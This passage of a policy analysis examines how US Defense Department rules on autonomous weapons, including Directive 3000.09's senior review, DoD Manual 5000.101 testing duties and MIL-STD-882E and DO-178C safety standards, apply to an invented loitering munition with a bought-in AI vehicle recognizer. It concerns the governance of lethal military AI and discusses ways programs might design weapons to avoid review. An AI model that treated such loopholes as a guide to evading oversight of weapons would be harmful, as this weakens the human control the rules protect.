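- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic jamming.

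An exemption removes only the three top officials from the process. The weapon still needs a legal review, verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. If it uses AI, the department's ethical principles for AI also apply, including traceability, which calls for auditable data sources and design procedures. The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to ensure that officials document why a weapon is exempt.

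### The munition with and without an operator's choice

In the first version of the invented loitering munition, the recognizer draws a box around a vehicle and the munition waits for an operator to confirm the target. The first step in the directive's flow chart for senior review is to determine whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the department intends it only for semi-autonomous use. This munition is intended only for semi-autonomous use, so it proceeds through ordinary acquisition without senior review, and would do so even if the recognizer came from a base model of unknown origin.

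In the second version, the operator chooses "tanks" and an area, and the munition attacks whichever tanks it finds there. Under the directive's glossary, a general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of tank, is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It also meets none of the exceptions on the rest of the flow chart, because it is not a supervised defense of a crewed platform, an installation or an uncrewed vehicle, and it is not limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force. This version therefore needs senior review, even though its recognizer could be the same file as the one in the first version.

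| What the operator does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms each vehicle before the munition dives | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects one particular formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Chooses a type of vehicle and an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Chooses a type and an area, then watches and can call off an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense |
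| Can switch the munition between confirming each target and attacking by type | Both modes | Yes |

The second row is less certain than it looks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive is unclear about whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A recognizer that has learned to identify types of vehicle cannot tell whether a particular tank belonged to the formation, so in practice the munition might attack any tank nearby. Just Security also argues that the department has not shown how broad a target group can be. Under the directive's glossary, "any armored vehicle" would plainly be too broad, which answers part of that complaint.

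A harder problem arises when a weapon can do more than the department intends it to do. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability but a semi-autonomous one by its intended use, and the flow chart also relies on intention. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still decide whether to attack each target. Users can reportedly operate what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

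An integrator could therefore ship the munition with its autonomous mode disabled and avoid senior review. Enabling the mode later would make the munition an autonomous weapon, and that modification would need review. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Removing the code that lets the munition dive without confirmation is a much stronger barrier to unapproved use than an instruction in the operator's manual.

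### What the officials have to verify

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to full engineering work. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. At this stage the officials review mostly designs and plans. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase the directive does not define. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. The officials also check how the design and the plan for using the weapon address risks to people and objects other than the target. They need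 a test plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, a plan for following the department's ethical principles.

For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify that training and controls have been shown to work, that testing has assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that lawyers have completed their review. They also check for monitoring that will detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department bought it. This includes a prototype given to a combat unit for real missions, but not one used only in an exercise.

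Neither stage includes a question about who trained the model, but two of the requirements can be hard to meet without the model developer. One is a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. If only the subcontractor has the training images and training software, the integrator cannot demonstrate this alone. The other is traceability, and an integrator that has only a file of parameters would struggle to show auditable data sources. But the traceability principle calls only for an "appropriate understanding" among "relevant personnel," so officials could decide that a thin record of the base model is enough.

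Any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of all such weapons. The waiver clause also does not cover the directive's testing section, so a munition fielded under a waiver would still need testing.

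### What changed in 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and Breaking Defense reported that the additions included the ethical principles, the flow chart and an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the review. It also quoted Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, calling it "not a major policy change." Human Rights Watch (2023) also concluded that the new version did not radically change the old one, and criticized it for that reason.

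Some of the smaller changes affect which weapons need review. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered only those defending staffed installations and crewed platforms. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and networked weapons that defend an installation from another location. The 2012 directive also stated that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing targets if it loses contact with its operator. The 2023 directive omits that sentence, though a weapon built to do this would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

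Other changes deal with AI more directly. The 2023 version adds the requirements for monitoring data inputs and for rapid reprogramming, and the definition of a specific target group. It also adds rules on when a modified weapon needs a new review, which matter most when a model's supplier keeps improving it.

### Retraining after approval

Suppose the department approves the munition's autonomous mode, and the subcontractor then retrains the recognizer on 500 images of snow-covered tanks. A modified weapon needs a new senior review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those the officials approved that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon.

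If the approval covered only desert use, sending the munition to fight in snow would probably require a new review, even if no one had retrained the model. If the approval already covered winter, the answer would depend on whether new parameter values amount to a substantially different algorithm. The directive does not define the term. Retraining usually leaves alone the structure of the network and the steps for running it, which an engineer could argue are the algorithm, but it changes what the recognizer does, often unpredictably. Replacing one vendor's mission software with another's, as the Air Force may do with its uncrewed fighters, would be a clearer change of algorithm, but it would matter for senior review only if the aircraft could choose targets without a person.

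The military service that owns the weapon first judges whether it needs senior review, because the service is responsible for submitting weapons that need approval. The working group, which includes representatives of DOT&E and the department's general counsel, can advise on that question, but only if the service asks.

If every retraining required two new approvals, the subcontractor could not correct errors quickly, which the directive also demands. But troops could end up using a model quite unlike the one the officials approved if retraining never required new approval. An approval could avoid both problems by stating in advance which kinds of retraining it covers and what test results a new version must achieve.

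Retesting is a separate duty that also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. Changes made to a weapon after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require retesting. The directive's more detailed wording fits conventional software better. It calls for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state," which is a record of the system's status. If the munition's states were "searching," "tracking" and "diving," a retrained recognizer could mistake more tractors for tanks without changing any of those states.

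### What is known about the review's use

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version took effect, a department spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The exemptions may explain much of this. The military has used Phalanx guns and the Aegis system to defend ships for decades, and such supervised defenses do not need senior review. The statement is consistent with the department building no other autonomous weapons, but also with its program offices designing weapons to stay within the exemptions.

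Officials have disclosed less since 2023. That August, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process," but suggested that the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. The public record suggests that at least one review may have begun, but doesn't show which weapon was reviewed or how the review ended.

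The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that require reports to Congress. The first requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The second requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The third, section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, covers waivers. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must send the committees a notice within 30 days after a waiver, giving the waiver's rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the subjects of the annual report. It does not require anyone to publish the notices, so the lack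 of a public notice is not evidence that the department has granted no waivers.

A Defense Department official also misdescribed the directive in June 2026, telling NOTUS that, according to the directive, the military has always kept a person "in the loop" when it uses autonomy. The 2023 text contains no such rule. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, had pointed out before the 2023 revision that department policy did not use the phrase "human in the loop." The directive allows a weapon to attack without an operator choosing the target, provided the weapon passes the review, falls into an exempt class or receives a waiver.

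### The overdue rewrite

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, which made the new version due on September 3. It also ordered annual reviews, because AI systems are changing quickly. No new text was public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. If it did issue one, it should have told the defense committees about the changes.

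A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that an update which weakened safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries (Gallego, 2026). He argued that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such an incident, which would give an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked Hegseth to explain by June 26, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of AI targeting aids. The memorandum calls for an update that supports "deliberate adoption" and respects the chain of command. It does not order Hegseth to shorten the senior review or to extend it to more weapons, though either change could fit that description.

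### Congress's proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress could make the review harder to weaken by putting it into law. Liang reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act would do this and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. The provisions, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

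The draft also requires features that let people exercise judgment over a weapon. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it, and the weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It must also record the data and logic it used to select targets. Recording the logic would be difficult for a learned component. The munition could save each image, the recognizer's scores and the model version, but the model's parameters contain no readable reasons. NOTUS noted that the draft does not describe what appropriate human judgment would look like. The required features do not settle this, because a weapon could have a working stop button but never give its operator time to use it.

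Another provision would create an incident repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be especially useful for bought-in models if each entry named the model and its version. Several weapons may contain recognizers built from the same base model, and a fault in one would be a reason to check the others. The draft would also require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS.

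None of this had become law, according to the latest public accounts. The committee reported its bill, S. 4784, on June 15. A motion to limit debate on whether to take it up failed in the Senate on July 14, with 50 votes for and 46 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own version of the authorization act 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, July 23, 2026). The two chambers have to agree on one text before the Senate's provisions can take effect, and no agreed text appears to have been public by early December.

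### Targeting aids outside the weapon

Suppose a language model at a headquarters reads surveillance reports and proposes 50 vehicles to attack. An officer approves the list, and 50 munitions are fired at them. Each munition is semi-autonomous, because a person selected its target. The directive does not cover the language model, because it is not a weapon, and the 2023 version made that exclusion explicit. Neither the munitions nor the model therefore needs senior review, even though software proposed all 50 targets. If the same software ran inside the munition and no officer approved the list, the munition would need the review.

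Just Security argues that the definitions have fallen behind this way of fighting. AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, as in the war in Iran, and companies are promoting AI agents that plan and carry out several steps on their own. A definition based on autonomy in the weapon may not cover autonomy in the network that connects many weapons.

The reply is that other rules already cover these tools. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz said that several other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind an officer who approves a strike with the help of a targeting aid. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the operator and the chain of command are responsible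 for the lawful use of any AI tool. The White House memorandum also ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, with the same 90-day deadline as the directive.

Practical considerations also support this division. The department has 378 uses of AI, and three top officials could not usefully examine every program among them that sorts reports. An officer who has time to check a proposed target can also catch mistakes that a munition acting alone would miss.

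The law of war defines a lawful attack and makes the officer answerable for the decision, but it does not require a senior official to establish, before anyone uses the language model, how often the model proposes the wrong building. The charge is therefore right about senior review, although targeting aids are still subject to other rules. The Senate draft would partly close the gap, since, according to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. A narrower fix would be to require advance approval only for tools that nominate specific targets, which would leave out most of the 378 uses.

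### What disclosure would settle

As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement that it had not. The department could show much of the review's reach without naming a weapon by publishing how many weapons have entered senior review since 2019, how many the officials approved or rejected at each stage, and how many received waivers. A count of weapons in each exempt class would be just as informative, and the directive already calls for officials to document exemption decisions. If the department had reviewed two weapons and exempted 60 as semi-autonomous, for example, the most important question would be how many of the 60 could choose their own targets after a software update.

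The most useful disclosure about learned components would be how officials decide whether a retrained model differs substantially from the one they approved, and how many weapons have gone through a second review because of such a difference. The department could also state which office approves targeting aids that nominate targets and what error rates that office has accepted. Publishing the new version of the directive would show whether the operator's role still determines which weapons need senior review.

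## Whether the test manuals and safety standards fit a bought-in model

Weapons that do not need senior review still need testing, and the Department of Defense has special rules for testing weapons with learned components. The main ones are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing and live-fire testing (trials of how well a weapon destroys its targets and withstands attack). The manual calls for testers to receive a good deal of information about a model's training, but it does not bind the companies that have that information. The older safety standards pose a different problem because they were written on the assumption that engineers could read software and link each part of it to a purpose.

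### What operational testers must receive

The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers weapons on every acquisition pathway, including secret programs. The department wrote it mainly for supervised learning and excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the vehicle recognizer in the invented munition, but not autonomy software trained by reinforcement learning or a language model that proposes targets. A weapon that contains the excluded software still has to go through ordinary operational testing.

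The department uses "must" for duties, "should" for advice and "may" for choices it leaves to the testers. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the weapon, together with the people who operate it. They may also test the model on its own. The images used for training and testing should represent real operations. Stricter rules apply to a further set of test images, the independent test dataset. Testers must withhold it from the developers. It will share no images with the training data and will include conditions that the training images did not cover.

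The weapon's overall test strategy must include a data card and a model card, the two short documents the department's guidebook only recommends. It must also give measures of the model's performance, such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the recognizer's "tank" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real tanks it finds. Suppose a range contains 100 tanks and the recognizer labels 90 objects as tanks, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80/90, or about 89%, and its recall is 80%. The manual sets no minimum for either, so each program must choose its own. The strategy must also cover simulation, teamwork between operator and machine, safety, the department's ethical principles for AI, and monitoring.

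The program manager must ensure that the test organizations can see the training data, the records that describe those data, and the model's technical specifications. Working with the developer, the program manager must also provide the trained model and the data rights that testers need to evaluate it. The testers' detailed plans must explain how the training data relate to the test data, including differences in where they came from, and state when, how and how often the developer trains the model.

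Testers need this access to do some of the other work the manual describes. They must define what counts as enough testing, and one measure the department suggests is how much the test images differ from the training images, which nobody can calculate without the training images. Testers also need the training images to check that they have followed the rule against shared images. If they build part of their collection from public photographs of tanks, some of those photographs may be among the millions the research group used to train the base model.

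### Whom the manual binds

These duties fall on the department's own people. The program manager has to get the training data, but the manual does not require the subcontractor to hand them over, and the integrator has to provide only what its contract requires. The department's wording on contracts is weaker. Testers "will work with" the program manager to inform contract terms, which may include access to training data, trained parameters, training settings and the developer's computing environment. A program manager could listen to the testers, leave those terms out and later be unable to provide the required access.

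Researchers often develop and test a model in one organization, but in defense acquisition a company develops the model and a separate government organization tests it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) identifies this division as one reason many methods from machine-learning research do not suit defense programs.

A base model adds a third organization, and the manual does not discuss base models. It describes training datasets as those used to train a model "for a specific DoD application." Read strictly, that covers the subcontractor's military images but not the research group's photographs, which had no military purpose when the group collected them. The glossary defines training data more broadly, as whatever a model uses to learn patterns. The manual also calls for the "pedigree" and "history" behind a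 model's training. A careful tester could cite these broader passages to ask about the base model, but a program office in a hurry could still rely on the narrower description.

### Testing after an update

The department expects testing to continue for as long as troops use the weapon. Before fielding, the program manager must write down what will trigger new tests. The test strategy must list the performance measures to recheck as sensors, data and threats change. Test organizations must help evaluate changes caused by deliberate updates or by drift, which is a growing mismatch between the conditions a model meets and those it learned from. They must automate tests as far as possible and support safeguards such as alerts and the ability to restore an earlier version.

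The manual lets each program decide what triggers a retest. For the invented munition, the program office could require every new parameter file to run against the same 2,000 withheld images, and send the munition back to the range if recall for any vehicle type fell by more than two percentage points. This rule would catch the retrained recognizer that improves in snow but gets worse in sand, provided the images included enough sand and the subcontractor reported every change.

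Some programs may not yet have planned how to monitor their systems after deployment. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials on ten weapons and tools that use AI. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were in early stages, so these answers do not show that the three programs were breaking the manual's rules.

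### Which documents bind and which advise

The manual binds organizations within the Department of War, although DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programs it oversees. *DoW Issuances*, the department's official list of manuals, showed no change to it in a version with entries as late as July 10, 2026. The Barrier Removal Board from the department's January 2026 strategy might still waive any part of the manual that no statute requires. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, but the model card requirement comes from the manual, so the board could probably waive the card without waiving the test.

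The two guidebooks on developmental testing are advice. In February 2025, the Department of Defense presented its guidebook on AI-enabled systems as "consensus-based guidance." When the department writes that testing "must be pervasive" throughout development, it means that testing will not be convincing otherwise. It recommends that testers join a project at the start, ensure requirements are testable, help shape how troops will use the system, and add mathematical proof methods to physical trials. It left a fuller treatment of safety engineering to a later edition, which is a significant omission for a weapon because a test team can follow the guidebook and still have little help fitting a trained model into the safety process.

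The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) states that it "is not a directive." It covers military systems that act physically on their own, whether their behavior comes from training or from complex written rules, but not software that only advises a person. It therefore covers autonomy software trained by reinforcement learning, which the binding manual excludes. The department lists "black box" components among the main difficulties, because nobody knows how they will perform in situations that testers did not try. It also warns that removing the operator from continuous control shifts responsibility for safety toward designers, developers and testers. Its recommended practices include assurance cases, adversarial testing and run-time assurance.

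The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February 25, sets binding responsibilities and procedures for testing systems against cyberattack during development. For learned components, developmental testers have only the guidebooks. This gap matters most for a bought-in model, because faults cost least to fix during development, while the subcontractor's engineers are still working on the model.

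The fourth department document, which the Chief Digital and AI Office announced in May 2024, is also guidance. It consists of four frameworks, covering the model by itself, the people who use it, its integration into a larger system, and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). For the munition, the tests would run from counting mistakes on test images to watching soldiers use the weapon on a range. The February 2025 guidebook has a section on the frameworks, so test teams can still find the frameworks' main ideas there.

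The frameworks' current status is less clear. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office moved its website to a new address and removed details about its priorities and structure. Its head, Cameron Stanley, promised that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue, but his promise did not mention guidance. A program office that wants the frameworks to apply should write the relevant parts into its own test plan.

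Advisory documents can still influence programs, but the GAO survey suggests their effect may be uneven. The department set out its six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, told NPR that people understood them to be important even though they were not rules. Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with them. A year before the survey, GAO found that the department's test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). The department's February 2025 guidebook recommends both practices for learned components, so on these points its advice was closer to leading practice than its policy was.

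### Grading software by hazard

The department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. Department policy requires program managers to use its method, and contractors must follow it when their contract cites it. For hardware, engineers assess risk by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. For software, they replace likelihood with how much control the software has, because nobody can reliably estimate how often a given piece of software will fail.

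Engineers choose a severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Any failure that could kill someone is catastrophic. They also place the software in one of five control categories. The severity and category together determine a grade called the software criticality index, with grade 1 requiring the most work. The standard's labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" depend on whether anything can prevent an accident after the software errs, so they do not match those in Directive 3000.09. The table applies the categories to the invented munition, assuming the safety team counts an attack on the wrong vehicle as an accident that could kill.

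| Control category | What it might mean in the munition | Grade | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The recognizer triggers the dive and nothing can stop it in time | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | The recognizer triggers the dive, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | A person must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | As above, without the code analysis |
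| Influential | The recognizer offers information that the operator does not need in order to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | The software only stores images for later training | 5 | No safety-specific work |

The choice of severity works for learned components, because a wrong attack does the same damage however the software was made. The choice of control category mostly works too, but the integrator has an incentive to claim that the operator is an independent safeguard. An operator who has two seconds to confirm a box drawn by the recognizer, and sees only the same camera image the recognizer used, may provide little independent protection. If the safety team accepts the claim, the software gets a lower grade and therefore less analysis.

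A learned component causes the most trouble in the analysis itself. At grade 1, for example, engineers can analyze the requirement to recognize tanks, but the training images determine most of what the recognizer will label a tank. They can review the architecture, meaning the layers of the network and the connections between them, but the same architecture could have learned to recognize cats. No detailed design explains why one set of parameters identifies a tank and another does not. The code that runs the model may be short and free of mistakes while the recognizer still labels tractors as tanks. In-depth testing remains possible, but it now has to provide the assurance that the standard expected from five activities together.

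MIL-STD-882E provides for missing work. If the required tasks for grade 1 software are incomplete, engineers must record its contribution to the weapon's risk as high. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone with sufficient authority can accept a high risk. Under department policy, the service's top acquisition official normally makes that decision. An integrator can therefore follow the standard with a model it did not train, but the result may be a high-risk finding that testing alone does not remove. The program office will be tempted to replace the missing analysis with extra tests and call the work complete.

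### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published it in 2011. Aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that software is safe, although it is not a law, and military programs can adopt it by contract. It would be more relevant to the uncrewed fighters than to a small loitering munition, though the munition's arming rule is a convenient example.

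Developers assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. They then derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, derive low-level requirements from those, and write code from the low-level requirements. Reviewers must be able to trace these links in both directions. They can start from the rule that the warhead must not arm within 300 meters and find the lines of code that enforce it, or start from any line and find the requirement it serves. If someone left in a shortcut that arms the warhead early during factory tests, it would not trace to any flight requirement, and the developers would have to remove it or show that nothing can activate it in flight.

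The developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of each decision. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's result by itself. A line that no test runs may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the line has no use.

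Low-level requirements are the first problem for a learned component. They are supposed to be detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information, but nobody can write requirements that detailed for recognizing a tank, which is why the subcontractor trained a model. A reviewer also cannot trace a model parameter back to a requirement.

The coverage measurement fails, and it could mislead people because the result may look perfect. The program that runs the recognizer performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with different numbers, so a handful of images might run every line and make every decision come out each way. The developers could report 100% coverage without having tried a tank under a camouflage net. In ordinary code, a gap in coverage points to untested behavior, but the recognizer's untested behavior lies in its parameters and doesn't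 show up as a gap.

Retraining also makes the method harder to apply. DO-178C requires developers to identify exactly which version they tested and to analyze the effects of each change. Identifying the version is easy, since a parameter file can have a version number. Analyzing a change is harder because it depends on tracing the change through the software, and training may alter every parameter at once. The Department of Defense describes fixed configurations for testing learned systems as "a thing of the past," because such systems are meant to keep evolving. A developer can still freeze a model for each release, but has to test it much more broadly than after a comparable change to written code.

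DO-178C remains useful for the program that runs the model. Developers can write exact requirements for its arithmetic, memory use and speed, and testers can check that it gives the same answers on the munition's small computer as on the subcontractor's machine. That comparison would catch errors introduced when engineers compress a model to fit. DO-178C also suits code written by an AI tool, since people can still read that code and trace it to requirements. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the department's September 2026 procedures for writing code this way, which is a separate practice from running a model inside a weapon.

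### Assurance cases as a replacement

An assurance case begins with a claim about the weapon and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The top claim for the munition might be that its autonomous mode is acceptably safe for attacking tanks in open country by day. One supporting claim would be that the recognizer seldom labels a civilian vehicle as a tank under those conditions. The evidence for this would be test results and facts about the training data. Another supporting claim would be that the munition stays inside the chosen area even if the recognizer fails, and the evidence would come from ordinary software analysis and flight tests.

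An assurance case suits learned components because it does not require developers to trace requirements to code. Engineers can use whatever evidence supports a claim, and reviewers can see where evidence is missing. If nobody knows what data the base model was trained on, reviewers can identify which claim is affected, and the program can narrow it. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based assurance process for the department, intended to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. Neither that proposal nor the September 2025 guidebook's recommendation of assurance cases is binding.

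The best-known method for building such a case around a trained model is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Researchers at the University of York in England published it in 2021 as free guidance, not as a standard that regulators enforce. Engineers work through six stages and write part of the argument at each:

1. **Scope.** The integrator works out which of the weapon's safety requirements depend on the recognizer and where the weapon will operate.
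2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn these into measurable requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of labeling tractors as tanks, and state the range of light, weather and viewing angles in which it must hold.
3. **Data.** The developer shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to meet those requirements, and explains any shortfall.
4. **Learning.** The developer records how it chose and trained the model, and tests it during development.
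5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the model on data that the developers did not use or see.
6. **Deployment.** The integrator shows that the model still meets its requirements inside the weapon and that the weapon can cope with its errors.

An integrator that buys a model loses control of some of the stages. It can do the first and last itself, lead the work on requirements, and arrange independent verification if it has suitable images. For the third and fourth stages it depends on the subcontractor, and where the base model matters it also depends on the research group. If the subcontractor had already finished training before the integrator wrote any safety requirements, the stages would also be out of order. Nobody would have chosen the images with a maximum error rate for tractors in mind, so the two companies would have to check an existing collection against a requirement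 written later.

Assurance cases have also failed in practice. A fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined the work. An integrator with a delivery date also has a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. A case for a bought-in model needs a reviewer who is paid to look for flaws in the argument and has access to the evidence behind it.

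### The aviation standards for machine learning

Aviation engineers have been trying to write something closer to a DO-178C for trained models. In 2021, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE jointly published a statement of how existing aviation standards fail to fit machine learning. They then began drafting a process standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE), which was still a draft in mid-2025. Its drafters limited the first edition to models that finish training before they enter service, so it excludes models that keep learning in flight.

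The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance based on a related idea called learning assurance. Developers write requirements for the data as well as the software. They verify the data, the training process and the trained model separately, then check the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. These checks replace part of what tracing provides, because a reviewer can connect a requirement about tanks in snow to a group of training images and to test results in snow, though not to individual parameters.

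These efforts would help an integrator that hired someone to train a model under its supervision. They help less with a model that already exists, because the developer has to plan and record much of the evidence during training. EASA's guidance is also for civil aviation and does not bind the US military. A program office could borrow parts of it for an uncrewed aircraft, but would have to decide for itself how to treat targets, decoys and an enemy who is trying to cause mistakes.

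### What the munition's integrator can supply

Suppose the integrator now has to assemble the file for the munition's operational test and safety review. The integrator has the recognizer's parameters, the program that runs them and a page of advertised accuracy figures. The table's first nine rows come from DoD Manual 5000.101, and the last two from MIL-STD-882E and AMLAS.

| Item | Can the integrator supply it without the model developer? |
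|---|---|
| Data card for the military images | **No.** The subcontractor knows how it selected, labeled and processed them, even if the government owns the originals |
| Data card for the base model's photographs | **No.** Only the research group may have the details, if anyone kept them |
| Model card | **In part.** The integrator can report its own test results but not the failures the developer saw in training |
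| Precision and recall on vehicles | **Yes,** if it has labeled images that the developer did not use |
| Training data and technical specifications for testers | **No** |
| Assurance that no independent test image was in the training data | **No.** Someone must compare the collections |
| Account of when, how and how often training took place, with version history | **No** |
| Tests of the recognizer inside the munition, with operators | **Yes** |
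| Monitoring plan and triggers for new tests | **In part.** The integrator can write the plan but needs notice of every change to the model |
| Hazard grade and supporting analysis under MIL-STD-882E | **In part.** It can grade the software and analyze the program that runs the model, but cannot explain the trained behavior |
| Data and learning stages of an AMLAS case | **No** |

The items marked "yes" concern the finished weapon, and most of those marked "no" concern training. An integrator without the developer's help can therefore show how the munition behaved in its trials, but has little basis for arguing that it will behave similarly in untested cases. The standards do not cover the statistical question of how much confidence a given number of trials can provide.

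### Requiring the evidence from the start

A program office can argue that all these gaps are avoidable if it puts the missing items in the solicitation, before companies bid, and makes the integrator pass the same duties on to its suppliers. The manual supports this approach by bringing testers into the contract discussion and listing much of the access they need. The department also has a newer manual for buying contractors' data, DoD Manual 5010.12. According to a policy summary on the AFACPO website, it took effect on November 21, 2025, replaced a 1993 version, and covers the acquisition, inspection and acceptance of technical and software data from solicitation until after award.

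This approach works well with the subcontractor, which has the training records, wants the sale and can price the extra work. The contract could require a data card and a model card with each version, a log of every training run, notice before any change, and access for government testers at the subcontractor's site if it will not release its data. The contract could also tie final payment to these items. A supplier that refused would lose the business to one that agreed, as long as another supplier had a good enough recognizer.

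When a program office writes the solicitation, it may not know whether bidders will use a trained model. It can include a conditional clause that applies to any learned component, including one added during prototyping. Hegseth's goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of release creates another difficulty, because each new version would need new documents as well as new tests. A developer could keep up if it produced the documents automatically during training, but probably not if it wrote them afterward.

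The remaining problem is the research group, which released its model before the program existed and has no contract with anyone in the chain. The integrator can ask the group for records and may get them, but it cannot require the group to reconstruct records that were never kept. If the program office writes its demands early enough, the subcontractor can choose a better-documented base model or train one itself, at a higher price and perhaps with lower accuracy. If the subcontractor has already built its recognizer on the undocumented model, the program office must either pay for a replacement or accept a narrower claim about where the munition is safe to use.

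## Whether testing the finished weapon can replace knowledge of the training

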